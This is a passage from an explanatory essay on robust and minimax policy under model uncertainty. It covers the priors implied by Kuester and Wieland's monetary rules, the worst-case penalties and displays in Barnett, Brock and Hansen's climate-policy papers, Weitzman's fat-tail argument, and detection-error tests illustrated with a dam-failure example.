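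Kuester and Wieland worked out which prior beliefs about these four models would lead a Bayesian bank to choose the minimax rule, to see whether the rule would fail the test Sims proposed.

Suppose, for example, that the bank chooses only one number, x, and its loss is 10 + (x − 1)² in model A and 8 + (x − 3)² in model B. At x = 1, which is best for A, the losses are 10 and 12. The bank can lower the larger loss by raising x until both losses equal 10.25, at x = 1.5. From there, raising x further would increase the loss in A at a rate of 1 and reduce the loss in B at a rate of 3. A Bayesian bank would choose the same x if it gave A a probability of three-quarters and B one-quarter, because the two effects, weighted by those probabilities, would cancel.

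With more models and more numbers to choose, the computer minimizes a ceiling that none of the losses may exceed. Each model's constraint has a Lagrange multiplier, the multipliers add up to one, and they are the priors that support the rule. A model whose loss stays below the ceiling gets a prior of zero. Kuester and Wieland found these priors and costs:

| Weight on output | Prior on Fuhrer–Moore model | Prior on Area-Wide Model | Increase in average loss | Reduction in worst-case loss |
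|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 17% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 98.9% | 1.1% | 9% | 7% |
| 1 | 96.1% | 3.9% | 6% | 7% |

The last two columns compare the minimax rule with the rule for a bank that gives each model a probability of 25%. The remaining two models always have a prior of zero, because neither produces the highest loss. The Fuhrer–Moore model, in which inflation is hardest to control, gets nearly all the weight. Kuester and Wieland thought most policymakers would find these priors too lopsided and that Sims's criticism would "ring true" with them.

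The Area-Wide Model still affects the rule, despite its prior of only 3.9%. When output has a weight of 1, the best rule for the Fuhrer–Moore model produces a loss of 5.2 in that model and 5.8 in the Area-Wide Model, so the minimax bank has to adjust the rule to lower the Area-Wide loss. The prior on the Area-Wide Model is small because its loss is so sensitive to the rule. For the priors to balance at 96.1 to 3.9, a small adjustment must lower the Area-Wide loss about 25 times as fast as it raises the Fuhrer–Moore loss.

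The same sensitivity makes the rule fragile. Kuester and Wieland changed its coefficients slightly, as an imprecise policymaker might, and found that small changes could cause large losses in the Area-Wide Model, where outcomes are poor if the central bank adjusts its interest rate too gradually. Such changes did much less damage under the rule based on equal priors. A policymaker who looked only at the priors might think she could safely ignore the Area-Wide Model, even though it is the model in which a small mistake is most likely to cause large losses.

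The priors also depend on how much the bank dislikes large misses. Kuester and Wieland replaced the squares in the loss function with higher powers, which make large misses count for more. As the power rose from 2 to 10, the prior on the Area-Wide Model rose from 3.9% to 21.8%, without any new evidence about the euro area. Output varies more in that model than inflation does in the Fuhrer–Moore model, and a higher power magnifies the difference.

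### Was the insurance cheap?

Kuester and Wieland describe the loss from using the minimax rule as moderate. They express it as an "implied inflation premium", the increase in the standard deviation of inflation that would do as much harm as using this rule instead of the best one for a given model. When output has a weight of 1, the premium in the Area-Wide Model is 0.77 percentage points for the minimax rule and 0.32 for the rule based on equal priors.

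They prefer this measure because percentages can exaggerate. If the bank ignores output, for example, using the Fuhrer–Moore rule in the Smets–Wouters economy raises the loss by 53%, but the premium is only 0.16 points because the loss was small to begin with. Levin and Williams's 2003 study of three models of the American economy measured the increase in loss as a percentage. According to Kuester and Wieland (2008), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, that study claimed that insurance could be prohibitively expensive for a bank that does not aim to stabilize both inflation and output. The revised paper disputes this for the euro area, where the treaty makes price stability the ECB's primary objective.

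The 2005 figures are consistent with both views. For a bank that ignores output, the minimax rule is almost the same as the best rule for the Fuhrer–Moore model. In the Area-Wide economy, that rule raises the loss by 126%, which is equivalent to a premium of 0.56 points. Across the four models, such a bank accepts a 17% higher average loss to reduce the worst loss by 7%. Whether this is moderate depends on how likely the bank thinks the worst model is, which the minimax rule does not take into account.

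Kuester and Wieland's compromise is a weighted average of expected and worst-case loss. In their example, a policymaker is almost certain that the Taylor-contract model is right but gives the worst case a weight of one half. When output has a weight of 1, the beliefs behind her rule put 50% on the Taylor-contract model, 47.6% on the Fuhrer–Moore model and 2.4% on the Area-Wide Model.

These beliefs look far more reasonable than a 96% prior on one model, but they lead to almost the same rule. Its response to inflation falls from 0.7 to 0.6, and its other two coefficients are the same to one decimal place. The premium in the Area-Wide Model is 0.78 points instead of 0.77. So a policymaker who rejects the minimax priors does not yet have a reason to reject the minimax rule, and adopting the compromise priors hardly reduces the largest premium. But the equal priors lead to a noticeably different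 rule.

In the 2008 version, Kuester and Wieland add another objection to minimax. A minimax bank chooses its rule according to which model gives the worst result, so it cannot use evidence about which model is true. Even if several years of data made the Fuhrer–Moore model look less and less likely, the bank would go on preparing for it. They propose using data from after the euro's introduction to update the probabilities in their compromise.

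### Whether the displays changed policy

In these studies, looking closely at the worst case, or at what the robust rule did, led researchers to revise their work. Onatski and Williams narrowed their set of models when every rule failed, then removed slow drift when they saw how much of the damage it caused. Removing it halved the rule's response to the output gap. Kuester and Wieland saw the priors behind their minimax rule and recommended a mixture instead. Hansen and Sargent changed their formulation because Dennis had found an error in the mathematics, not because they judged a worst case implausible.

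Except in that last case, the people who calculated the results also judged them. Onatski and Williams chose the set, examined the worst case and decided which frequencies to drop. They explain each step, and a reader can compare the rules before and after. But no outside group of economists assessed whether a slow drift in inflation was believable, and a different group might have wanted to keep it in the set.

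There is less evidence about the central banks themselves, though their officials were interested in the subject. At an ECB conference in December 1999, the bank's president, Willem Duisenberg, spoke of the "large uncertainties" that the new currency had created, and its chief economist, Otmar Issing, welcomed research on rules that work across different models. Several of the researchers worked at the Federal Reserve, and they state in their papers that their views are not necessarily the institution's. Tetlow and von zur Muehlen list studies of Bayesian uncertainty from the central banks of Britain, Canada, Sweden, Australia and New Zealand.

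Onatski and Williams, Dennis, and Kuester and Wieland (2005) all design rules for a hypothetical central bank. None of them documents an actual decision in which officials looked at a worst-case model, judged whether it was plausible and set an interest rate accordingly, although a bank may have made such a calculation internally.

Tetlow and von zur Muehlen quote one policymaker, former Federal Reserve vice-chairman Alan Blinder, on how he dealt with rival models. His advice was to simulate a policy on as many models as possible, then "throw out the outlier(s), and average the rest". A central banker who followed this advice could discard the worst case before anyone checked whether it was plausible.

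## What did the worst cases behind robust climate policy look like?

Blinder's advice to throw out the outlier and average the rest is risky in climate policy because one outlying model can account for most of the expected harm. Barnett, Brock and Hansen (2021), in *Climate Change Uncertainty Spillover in the Macroeconomy*, use three models of how warming would affect the world economy. With the coefficients in their appendix, 3 degrees of warming reduces the economy's productive capacity by 2% in one model, 4% in another and 33% in the most severe. A planner who thinks the three equally likely expects a 13% loss, but if she discards the most severe model, she expects a 3% loss.

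Her policy therefore depends heavily on how much weight she gives the severe account. Michael Barnett, William Brock and Lars Hansen set out to display that weight. They presented their draft at a conference in April 2021, circulated a revision that August and published the article in 2022. Some of the displays changed between April and August.

### From a tonne of carbon to lost output

An imaginary planner chooses carbon emissions for the whole world. Emissions help produce things people want, but they also warm the planet, which reduces what the economy can produce later. The planner is unsure how much of the carbon stays in the atmosphere, how much that carbon warms the planet, and how much the warming harms the economy.

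For the physical part, Barnett and colleagues borrowed results from climate scientists, who had fed the same pulse of 100 billion tonnes of carbon into many models. They took nine models of the carbon cycle and sixteen of temperature and paired each with each, which gave 144 combinations. In all of them, warming peaks about a decade after the pulse and then hardly changes. One number can therefore stand for each combination, its permanent warming per trillion tonnes of carbon, and the values run from roughly 1 to 3 degrees. Call this number θ. Leaving out one slow source of variation, the model of warming is

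warming in a year = emissions × (θ + 2.23 × shock)

where emissions are in trillions of tonnes and the shock is normal with a mean of zero and a variance of one.

The baseline gives all 144 combinations the same weight. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that this makes sense only if someone considers the results of all the combinations equally plausible. The combinations are not independent of one another, because they come from only 25 models.

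For the economic part, let y be warming in degrees. The share of productive capacity that survives is exp(−D), with

D = 0.00018y + 0.0022y² + (γ/2)(y − 2)²

where the last term applies only above 2 degrees. The coefficient γ sets how steeply damage rises after that point. It is zero in the "low" function, which approximates work by the economist William Nordhaus, and 0.039 in the "high" function, which follows Martin Weitzman's argument for steeper losses. Barnett and colleagues added an "extreme" function, with γ at 0.771, in response to scientists' calls to keep warming below 2 degrees. They chose the word as a description and offered no new evidence about how probable any of the three is.

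All three functions are identical up to 2 degrees, where the loss is still below 1%. The planner learns which one is right only as warming approaches 2 degrees. Until then she gives each a baseline probability of one-third.

### Pricing carbon with worst-case probabilities

The social cost of carbon is the money value of the harm done by emitting one more tonne. Ideally, a government would charge emitters a tax equal to this cost. *Pricing Uncertainty Induced by Climate Change* (Barnett, Brock and Hansen, 2019; journal version 2020) treats it as an asset price. A share is worth the discounted value of its future dividends, and a tonne of carbon has a negative price because it brings future losses instead.

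A planner who doubts her models averages those losses using the worst-case probabilities instead of the baseline ones. Suppose a tonne of carbon does $10 of harm under a mild damage function and $100 under a severe one. If the baseline gives the two functions equal weight, the social cost of a tonne is $55. If the worst case puts 60% on the severe function, the cost rises to $64. Readers can then decide whether to accept the higher price by judging whether 60% is reasonable.

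Climate economists have long argued about which discount rate to apply to distant damage. Barnett and colleagues reply that no single rate can capture doubt about models, because that doubt changes the probabilities assigned to different futures. Their earlier paper used only the low and high damage functions, and the planner never learned which was right. They later wrote that its examples only "scratch the surface" of measuring climate uncertainty, and they tried to go further in the 2021 paper.

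### The displays in the April draft

Barnett and colleagues cite Good when they explain how they choose the penalties. They inspect the altered probabilities and consider a penalty too low if readers could easily dismiss the probabilities it produces as too extreme.

The first case sets a penalty of 5 on both the shocks and the damage functions. In the resulting worst case, the weights on the damage functions shift from one-third each towards the more severe ones, and the weight on the extreme function rises as the planet warms. The temperature shocks barely change.

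They also express the penalty as a coefficient of risk aversion, which is more familiar. At a penalty of 5, the planner behaves like someone who trusts her model completely but has a coefficient of 21. Such a person would pay about 7% of her wealth to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing 10% of it. Barnett and colleagues call 21 large but say that economists who study asset prices do not usually reject it. With the model's discount rate of 1% a year, the coefficient equals 1 + 1/(0.01ξ), where ξ is the penalty, so it is 101 at a penalty of 1 and 334 at a penalty of 0.3. The paper uses both of these penalties for climate risks, and hardly anyone would defend coefficients that high as ordinary risk aversion.

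The same penalty of 5 has a large effect on expected economic growth. In a model of American growth without climate damage, Barnett and colleagues find that the worst case lowers the average shock to productivity growth by 0.715 standard deviations a year and a separate shock to the productivity of capital by 0.170. They calculate a detection half-life of about ten years. Doubling the penalty to 10 halves the shifts and raises the half-life to about forty years.

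Economists have records much longer than ten years. If a statistician could observe both shocks directly, the formula for constant shifts gives an error rate of 12% after ten years and only 0.1% after seventy. An error rate of 0.1% is far below the usual 10% standard, so she could reject the worst case too easily. With the penalty at 10, the seventy-year rate would be 6%, which is much closer to the standard.

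Barnett and colleagues set the growth channel aside instead of raising its penalty, partly because economists have little idea what causes such long-lived changes in growth. They concentrated on climate and damage, reducing the penalty on the temperature shocks to 0.3 and leaving the penalty on the damage functions at 5. The worst case then raises the average temperature shock by 0.114 standard deviations. Multiplying that by 2.23 gives about 0.25 degrees of extra warming per trillion tonnes of carbon. The half-life is about 400 years, so a statistician with a century of data would still confuse the two models 28% of the time.

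Growth permanently affects everything the planner cares about, so the opponent gains a great deal by distorting it. If the planner had applied the 0.3 penalty to growth as well, the worst case would have lowered the average productivity shock by about twelve standard deviations. Separate penalties avoid this, but the analyst then has more numbers to choose.

When Barnett and colleagues lowered the penalty on the damage functions to 0.3 too, nearly all the weight moved to the extreme function, leaving the planner virtually certain that 3 degrees of warming would destroy a third of the economy's capacity. The change is so abrupt because the tilt is exponential. Suppose a penalty of 5 doubles the odds of the extreme function relative to the low one. If the welfare difference between them stays the same, a penalty of 0.3 multiplies those odds by about 100,000.

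| What the planner doubts | Penalty | Displayed worst case | Detection half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | 5 | Average shock lower by 0.715 standard deviations | About 10 years, with the capital shock included |
| Temperature shocks | 0.3 | Average shock higher by 0.114 standard deviations | About 400 years |
| Weights on 144 climate combinations | 0.01 | Average warming higher by about 0.25 degrees per trillion tonnes | None given |
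| Three damage functions | 5 | Weights tilt towards severe damage | None given |
| Three damage functions | 0.3 | Nearly all weight on extreme damage | None given |

The damage functions have no half-life because the planner sees only one jump, which Barnett and colleagues say leaves little to learn from.

### A penalty chosen for the picture it produced

In the calculation for the table's third row, the opponent changes the weights on the 144 climate combinations, at a penalty of 0.01, instead of shifting the temperature shocks. Barnett and colleagues plot histograms of θ for equal weights and for the worst case. The worst-case histogram lies further to the right, towards stronger warming, but remains spread out. They judge the shift not to be extreme.

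They say they set the penalty at 0.01 "in part to achieve this outcome", meaning an average shift essentially equal to the 0.25 degrees they had already obtained from the temperature shocks.

This is the loop that Balter and Pelsser described, and Barnett and colleagues are unusually open about it. They report that the two calculations lead to almost the same emissions and social cost of carbon, but they matched the shifts beforehand, so the agreement isn't evidence that either calculation is right. Because of the loop, the histogram also can't confirm that 0.01 was a good penalty.

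The real input is the shift of a quarter of a degree, which is easier to judge than a penalty. Someone could ask climate scientists whether the average of these models might plausibly understate warming by that much. The scientists could even set a limit in advance, as Giacomini and colleagues proposed for other parameters. Barnett and colleagues instead relied on their own judgement while looking at the histogram.

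In the August version, Barnett and colleagues keep the penalty of 0.01 and report a shift of 0.26 degrees. They now present the histogram as a way to check whether the penalty is reasonable, and conclude that it is. Later, for a more complicated economy, they double the penalty to 0.02 so that the worst-case histogram will look much like the earlier one. They have good reason to change it, because the same penalty can imply very different degrees of pessimism in different models.

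### Emissions and the price of carbon

In the April draft, each of the three more pessimistic planners emits less than one who trusts the baseline. The added uncertainty raises the social cost of carbon by about 20%. Barnett and colleagues also tested two simplifications. Letting warming build up gradually after each emission, with a half-life of six years, made very little difference. Limiting the planner to 3,000 billion tonnes of fossil carbon also made very little difference, except when damage was low.

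To find which doubts raised the price, they then held the path of emissions fixed, let the opponent distort one part of the model at a time, and recalculated the cost. With a penalty of 5 on the damage functions and 0.01 on the climate weights, the doubts together account for 20% to 30% of the social cost of carbon. Doubts about how carbon warms the planet matter much more than doubts about how long it stays in the atmosphere. Doubts about damage account for well under half of the total at first and more than half after a century.

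The separate effects of the doubts do not sum to the total effect, because doubts about warming matter more when damage is steep. Barnett and colleagues therefore also tested the doubts in pairs. Doubts about temperature and damage together produce about three-quarters of the total effect, while doubts about temperature and the carbon cycle together produce between a third and a half.

With the damage penalty at 0.3, the total rises to between 30% and 60%. Lowering the penalty further could add almost nothing, because the extreme function already has nearly all the weight, and Barnett and colleagues treat this result as an upper limit on what damage uncertainty can contribute. Someone who rejects near-certainty of extreme damage should also reject the larger price increase, but that is no reason to reject the smaller one.

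These percentages apply only to the planner's own path, on which she has already cut emissions to stay away from the dangerous range. In the August version, warming on that path does not reach 1.5 degrees for another fifty to seventy-five years. If governments let emissions continue as usual, warming would reach the uncertain range much sooner, and the opponent would gain more by distorting the damage. This is also why the town without a flood barrier had a more frightening worst case than the town with one. An analyst advising a government that will not follow the planner's path would have to calculate and display a new worst case.

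### What changed in August

The revised paper replaces the three damage functions with twenty, each with a baseline probability of 5%. It also makes the threshold uncertain. At some point between 1.5 and 2 degrees of warming, a sudden event reveals which function is right. The chance of this event in a given year is about 2% at 1.6 degrees, 18% at 1.8 and one-third at 1.9.

Early revelation increases the damage because the steep part of the function then starts at a lower temperature. The twenty values of γ range from zero to about one-third, less than half the April draft's extreme value. If we keep the other coefficients from April, the steepest new function removes about 17% of productive capacity at 3 degrees when the revelation comes at 2 degrees, and about a third when it comes at 1.5. The revised planner can therefore still lose as much as in April, but only if the revelation comes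 early and the steepest function is correct.

Barnett and colleagues show the worst-case weights on the twenty functions at penalties of 5, 1 and 0.3. They call the weights at 0.3 "arguably extreme" and find the other two sets much harder to dismiss. The main results they quote are for a penalty of 1. At that penalty, the planner emits about 20% less than if she trusted the baseline, and the social cost of carbon is 20% to 30% higher at the same level of warming.

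These effects are one result stated in two ways. In this model, the benefit of the last tonne emitted is inversely proportional to total emissions, and the planner emits until that benefit equals the social cost. So if emissions are 20% lower, the social cost must be 25% higher (1 divided by 0.8).

After inspecting three worst cases, Barnett and colleagues doubted the most severe and drew their main numbers from a milder one. But they showed the worst cases as histograms to readers of an economics paper, and no climate scientist or outside economist had to approve them. A penalty of 1 also corresponds to a risk aversion of 101, and they now concede that a reader might dismiss their choice of penalty as too extreme on that ground. They still report the growth shifts of 0.715 and 0.170 at a penalty of 5.

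The programme for the NBER's *Macroeconomics Lecture* (2021) lists Mar Reguant of Northwestern University and Per Krusell of Stockholm University as the conference draft's two discussants. Reguant (2021) and Krusell (2021) each published a comment alongside the article. Barnett and colleagues thank them for help with later revisions, and in their closing section they answer several objections without saying who raised them.

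One objection was that the thresholds of 1.5 and 2 degrees are fairly arbitrary policy guides with little scientific support. Barnett and colleagues agree, and they recalculate with thresholds of 1.75 and 2.25 degrees. They find similar behaviour, except that the planner reduces emissions at higher temperatures. They also accept that the damage functions are improvised and that a better analysis would use much more evidence. The objection matters for the display because a reader who finds the twenty weights reasonable may still doubt the twenty damage functions.

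### Fear that clean technology will be late

So far the planner could reduce warming only by giving up the benefits of emissions. The August paper also describes an economy in which she can pay to cut emissions and new technology may help. A first breakthrough halves both the cost of cutting emissions and the carbon emitted per unit of output. A second makes the economy carbon-neutral. Under the baseline, each breakthrough takes an average of twenty years to arrive.

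In this economy the planner worries most about the first breakthrough. At a penalty of 5, the worst case lowers its probability by about a quarter, and at 2.5 by about 70%, which Barnett and colleagues again call arguably extreme. If the reductions apply to the annual rate, the expected wait rises from twenty years to about twenty-seven at a penalty of 5 and sixty-seven at 2.5, and an engineer could say whether either delay is believable.

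The distortion of the damage functions is now modest. Technology may arrive before the economy reaches the dangerous temperatures, so severe damage threatens the planner less. She is also less cautious about emissions at the start. Adding a technology to the model changed both the recommended policy and the worst case, even though nobody had learned anything new about the climate.

Barnett, Brock and Hansen followed up this result with Hong Zhang in a conference draft, *How Should Climate Change Uncertainty Impact Social Valuation and Policy?* (2024). They find that technological innovation is the dominant source of uncertainty. Their planner both cuts emissions immediately and invests heavily in research and development.

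Pessimism about research could push investment either way. A planner who thinks a breakthrough is less likely has less reason to pay for research, but she also expects to suffer more if the breakthrough never comes. Barnett, Brock and colleagues (2026) report in *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy* that greater concern about uncertainty leads to more investment over a substantial range of settings. They first released a paper under that title in September 2024, and the latest version, from April 2026, broadens the question from the price of carbon to the social value of research.

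The physical and economic doubts in this later work are familiar. In slides from May 2026, Barnett and colleagues again start from the 144 climate combinations, and they show the range of damage functions for events at 1.75 and 2.25 degrees. A reader needs these displays to see which possibilities are open to the opponent, and the worst-case weights to see how much weight he puts on each.

### Worst cases in other climate studies

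Several other economists have applied robust or ambiguity-averse methods to climate policy. The information a reader would need to apply Good's criterion depends on the method.

In a 2018 study, John Hassler, Krusell and Conny Olovsson took one range for how strongly carbon warms the planet and another for how strongly warming harms the economy, and compared policies at the ends of both ranges. They assigned no probabilities to the values in either range. Barnett and colleagues describe this as a simple form of robust decision-making in which the opponent may choose any probabilities.

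The study has no implied weights, but we can work out what they would be for a maxmin planner. If strong warming combined with severe damage gives the largest loss under every policy, she chooses the best policy for that combination, as if she gave it a probability of 100%. Few people who had read the climate literature would hold that belief.

Hassler and colleagues focused more on the harm from policy mistakes. They found that a carbon tax that is too low does much more damage than one that is too high, because an economy that taxes carbon unnecessarily can switch to other energy sources fairly cheaply. This comparison is closer to minimax regret than to maxmin, and the two criteria can imply very different beliefs. Armon Rezai and Frederick van der Ploeg applied both criteria to rival climate models in 2017.

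Suppose the best carbon tax is $20 in a mild model and $100 in a severe one, and that the loss from a wrong tax grows with the square of the error. Suppose also that an error in the severe model causes three times the loss of an equal error in the mild one. Minimax regret then gives a tax of about $71. A Bayesian planner would choose the same tax if she gave the severe model a probability of 37%. If losses are always higher in the severe model, maxmin gives a tax of $100, which the planner would choose only if she gave that model a probability of 100%. A reader might find a probability of 37% reasonable but 100% absurd.

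Antony Millner, Simon Dietz and Geoffrey Heal (2013) instead used the "smooth ambiguity" approach, as did Loïc Berger, Johannes Emmerling and Massimo Tavoni (2017). The planner starts with a weight for each model and dislikes variation in how well she would do across models. At the policy she chooses, she acts as if she had shifted weight toward the models in which she does badly. In one special case, this shift is the same exponential tilt that Barnett and colleagues apply to their 144 combinations.

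Barnett and colleagues note that robustness did not motivate Millner, Dietz and Heal. Economists who use smooth ambiguity usually treat the planner's aversion as a matter of taste, but their models still imply tilted weights, which an analyst can report with little extra work. Berger and colleagues used experts' judgements about climate catastrophes as inputs, so a reader could compare the tilted weights with those judgements.

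In 2020 Ivan Rudik modeled a planner who updates her estimates of climate damage as she observes it, but who also fears that her damage function has the wrong form. Barnett and colleagues point out that their planner can learn nothing about steep damage until the event that reveals it. Researchers would have to display the worst case for Rudik's planner at several dates, because new evidence could rule out an earlier one.

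Stergios Athanassoglou and Anastasios Xepapadeas used robust control in 2012 to study a stock of pollution whose behaviour is uncertain. More doubt about that behaviour always led their planner to spend more on limiting the damage, but not always to cut pollution more. Displaying their worst-case model would mean showing the shift in the average shock to the stock.

| Study | Treatment of doubt | What a reader would need to see |
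|---|---|---|
| Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson | Compares policies at extreme values, without probabilities | The prior that would support a chosen policy |
| Rezai and van der Ploeg | Maxmin and minimax regret over rival models | A separate supporting prior for each criterion |
| Millner, Dietz and Heal | Smooth ambiguity over climate models | The tilted weights on the models |
| Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni | Smooth ambiguity, with expert judgements | The tilted weights beside the experts' own views |
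| Rudik | Learning and fear of misspecified damage | The worst-case damage at several dates |
| Athanassoglou and Xepapadeas | Robust control of a pollution stock | The shift in the average shock |
| Barnett and colleagues | Separate penalties for weights and models | Worst-case histograms and mean shifts, which they publish |

A worst case can favour either stricter or looser climate policy. *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025), a summary by the publisher KeAi of research by Peixin Liu and others, reports that a planner cuts emissions more if she dislikes ambiguity about warming or damage, but less if she dislikes ambiguity about the cost of cutting them. An analyst who lets the opponent distort only the climate has therefore already decided that caution will mean larger cuts, whatever the displayed probabilities look like.

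### Carbon prices set by governments

Barnett and colleagues do not describe any government that has used their method to set a carbon price, and they warn against using their results that way. In the August paper, they call their figures "not good candidates for numerical values to post on EPA webpages" (the EPA is the US Environmental Protection Agency). The models were preliminary and left out other taxes, political constraints and the difficulty of coordinating many countries. The researchers call their work "quantitative storytelling" and sympathize with critics who think existing climate-economy models are of little use for setting policy.

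American officials have estimated the social cost of carbon in a different way. In 2017 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine recommended that officials divide the estimate into four modules, for the economy, the climate, damage and discounting. Analysts run many combinations of inputs through the modules to produce a histogram of possible costs. Barnett and colleagues object that this leaves uncertainty outside the decision. Their worst-case probabilities for the climate depend on how steeply damage may rise with warming, so separate teams cannot calculate an adjustment for each module and combine the results afterwards.

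Officials have sometimes allowed for pessimism by using a high value from the histogram of estimated damage. In 2010 an American interagency group published four values for the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide. One was the average at a discount rate of 3%, about $21. Another was the 95th percentile at the same rate, about $65, which the group included to represent higher-than-expected damage.

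The $65 is a bad outcome under the baseline distribution, and the group did not change the odds to get it. To treat it as a robust price, an official would have to find the tilted distribution under which $65 is the average and then judge whether that distribution is plausible. If the simulated costs had followed an exponential distribution, for example, the chance of a cost above $65 would be about 37% under the tilted distribution, compared with 5% under the baseline, and climate scientists and economists could have debated the 37% figure.

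## Can the worst case be tested when the catastrophe has never happened?

If climate scientists and economists had debated that 37%, they would have had no record of such damage to consult. Barnett and colleagues faced the same problem in their 2021 draft. They calculated detection half-lives for shocks that arrive every year, but wrote that such measures "seem less relevant" to the one-off event that reveals how steep climate damage is.

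Suppose a statistician tried the test anyway. The draft's baseline gives three damage functions a probability of one-third each, and its most pessimistic worst case puts nearly all the probability on the extreme one. Before the event, she has no data that bear on these weights. After it, she picks the worst case if the extreme function appears and the baseline otherwise. She is wrong a third of the time if the baseline is true and almost never if the worst case is true, so the detection error averages about 17%. This is above the usual 10% minimum, so the worst case passes even though it makes extreme damage nearly certain. Her one observation also comes too late to help the planner, who by then knows the damage function and no longer needs the weights.

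### A fifty-fold difference that passes the test

Suppose the reservoir manager's dam has never failed. Her baseline gives it a 0.1% chance of failing in any year, and her worst case gives it a 5% chance. A statistician watches for ten years, then picks the baseline if the dam is still standing and the worst case if it has failed. If the baseline is true, the statistician is wrong only when the dam fails, which has a 1% chance. If the worst case is true, the statistician is wrong whenever the dam survives, which has a 61% chance. The detection error is the average of the two, about 31%, so a worst case with fifty times the baseline hazard easily passes the detection-error test.

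After 50 years the two errors are 5% and 8%, averaging about 6.5%. The worst case stops meeting the 10% standard after about 36 years, a long time to wait before deciding whether to strengthen a dam.

The test hardly depends on the baseline. With ten quiet years, any hazard up to about 17% a year meets the 10% standard. If the manager's baseline were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the limit would be 16%. An analyst who chose ξ by detection error could show nearly the same alarming hazard for a badly built dam and a very well built one.

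The years without a failure do not make the 5% figure credible either. They favour the baseline over the worst case by only 1.6 to 1, which is too little to change the manager's view much, whatever it was. A single failure would favour the worst case by about 31 to 1, but that is the event she wants to prevent.

### How large losses swamp the baseline

This matters more because the penalty doesn't keep the worst case near the baseline when a loss is very large. The opponent multiplies the odds of a disaster by exp(loss/ξ), so a loss of only 4.7 times ξ is enough to raise the disaster's probability from 0.1% to 10%.

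| Loss divided by ξ | Worst-case probability, baseline 0.1% | Worst-case probability, baseline one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | 0.0007% |
| 4.7 | 10% | 0.01% |
| 7 | 52% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 96% | 2% |
| 14 | 99.9% | 55% |

With the penalty ξ set at 0.5, the town's planner had a worst case for the flood barrier that a hydrologist could accept. At the same penalty, the worst-case model would raise the probability of a dam failure from 0.1% to 10% if the failure did 2.4 times as much damage as an ordinary flood, and to 96% if it did five times as much.

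When the loss is this large, the robust loss is approximately

loss − ξ ln(1/p)

where p is the baseline probability. Two engineers who disagree about p by a factor of a thousand will disagree about the robust loss by only 6.9ξ. Years of careful work on the probability may therefore change the recommendation less than a rough guess about how bad the disaster would be.

A fixed limit on relative entropy avoids this problem if the loss has a known size. With a limit of 0.37, the opponent can raise the probability from 0.1% to at most 10%, however much damage a dam failure would do. But the manager still has to justify the 10%, and the detection test cannot show whether that figure is justified.

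When unbounded losses make the calculation break down, the analyst can fix it by capping the losses, but the choice of cap may then determine the result. For a disaster with a baseline probability of one in a million, raising the cap from 10ξ to 14ξ increases its worst-case probability from 2% to 55%.

### Weitzman's argument about fat tails

Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, argued that this breakdown occurs in climate policy even without an imaginary opponent. Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, calls a distribution fat-tailed if its moment generating function is infinite, which for losses means that the average of exp(k × loss) is infinite for positive values of k. The robust planner's calculation fails under the same condition, with 1/ξ in place of k. For Weitzman, the loss is the fall in the logarithm of consumption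 and k is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. One more unit of consumption set aside for the worst futures then has infinite expected value to an ordinary expected-utility maximiser.

Weitzman thinks fat tails are hard to avoid because people have to estimate how variable the world is. Suppose an engineer knows that a quantity follows a bell curve. If she also knows its mean and standard deviation, the chance that the next observation lies more than five standard deviations above the mean is about 1 in 3.5 million. If she has to estimate both from ten observations, and starts with no opinion about them, the chance rises to about 1 in 2,000 under a standard Bayesian calculation. More observations make the tail thinner, but it remains fat in Weitzman's sense however many she collects.

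For climate change he used 22 published estimates of climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. He weighted them equally and estimated a chance of about 5% that sensitivity exceeds 7 degrees and about 1% that it exceeds 10. Allowing for the carbon that warming would release, for example from thawing permafrost, he got roughly a 5% chance of more than 10 degrees of eventual warming and a 1% chance of more than 20. He called these "wildly-uncertain unbelievably-crude ballpark estimates" and doubted that anyone had a clearly better method.

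Weitzman (2012), in *A Precautionary Tale of Uncertain Tail Fattening*, adds that simple averaging gives the most alarming model more influence as outcomes get worse. Suppose warming has passed some threshold, and the chance of going further halves with each extra degree in one model but with every two degrees in another. A planner who thinks the models equally likely gives at least ten more degrees a probability of 1.6%, and 97% of that figure comes from the second model. Far out in the tail, she acts almost as if the more frightening model were true, even though she has no worst-case opponent. To judge whether 1.6% is reasonable, a critic has to ask why she gave that model a weight of one half, and nobody has observations from that far out to check the weight against.

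Weitzman's infinite result depends on assuming that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Robert Pindyck argued in 2011 that this assumption makes little sense. If that value has an upper bound, the expectation is finite even with a fat tail, and a thin-tailed distribution can sometimes justify spending more on prevention than a fat-tailed one. William Nordhaus objected that the result also requires very strong aversion to risk, a very fat tail and a society that cannot learn and act in time.

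Weitzman had removed the infinity before Pindyck's objection did, using a number similar to the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay to reduce small risks of death. Weitzman's number measures how much consumption people would give up to reduce the risk of losing civilization or the natural world as they know it. He accepts that the policy advice then depends heavily on this number, which is presumably very large.

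The more lasting part of his argument is about where to cut off the tail. If the tail is thin, an analyst can ignore outcomes beyond some point and show that the answer barely changes. She may have to include very extreme outcomes before that is true of a fat tail. She can check by moving the cut-off and solving again. If the recommendation keeps changing, she is asking readers to accept her cut-off as well as her worst case.

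Another check, based on Nordhaus's point about learning, is whether the worst case allows people to respond to what they learn. If the disaster would develop slowly and people could still reverse it, a worst case that assumes they never respond is too severe. But if the harm would be sudden or irreversible, they may learn the truth too late to act on it.

### Testing the steps towards a catastrophe

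Some catastrophes require several things to go wrong, and engineers can observe each of them separately. Suppose the dam fails only if a severe storm fills the reservoir and the spillway gate jams. Severe storms come once every ten years, and in the baseline the gate jams 1% of the time, which gives the hazard of 0.1% a year. For the hazard to be 5%, the gate would have to jam half the time.

With ten tests of the gate, the manager could tell these two possibilities apart with an error of less than 1%. If she relied on dam failures alone, she would need about 150 years of observation to do as well, assuming the dam was rebuilt after each failure.

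The tests can show that a particular route to disaster is less likely than the worst case implies, but not that it is the only route. They may also miss a connection between the steps. For example, if storms carry tree trunks into the spillway, a gate that opens reliably on a calm day may jam during a storm, when the manager needs it.

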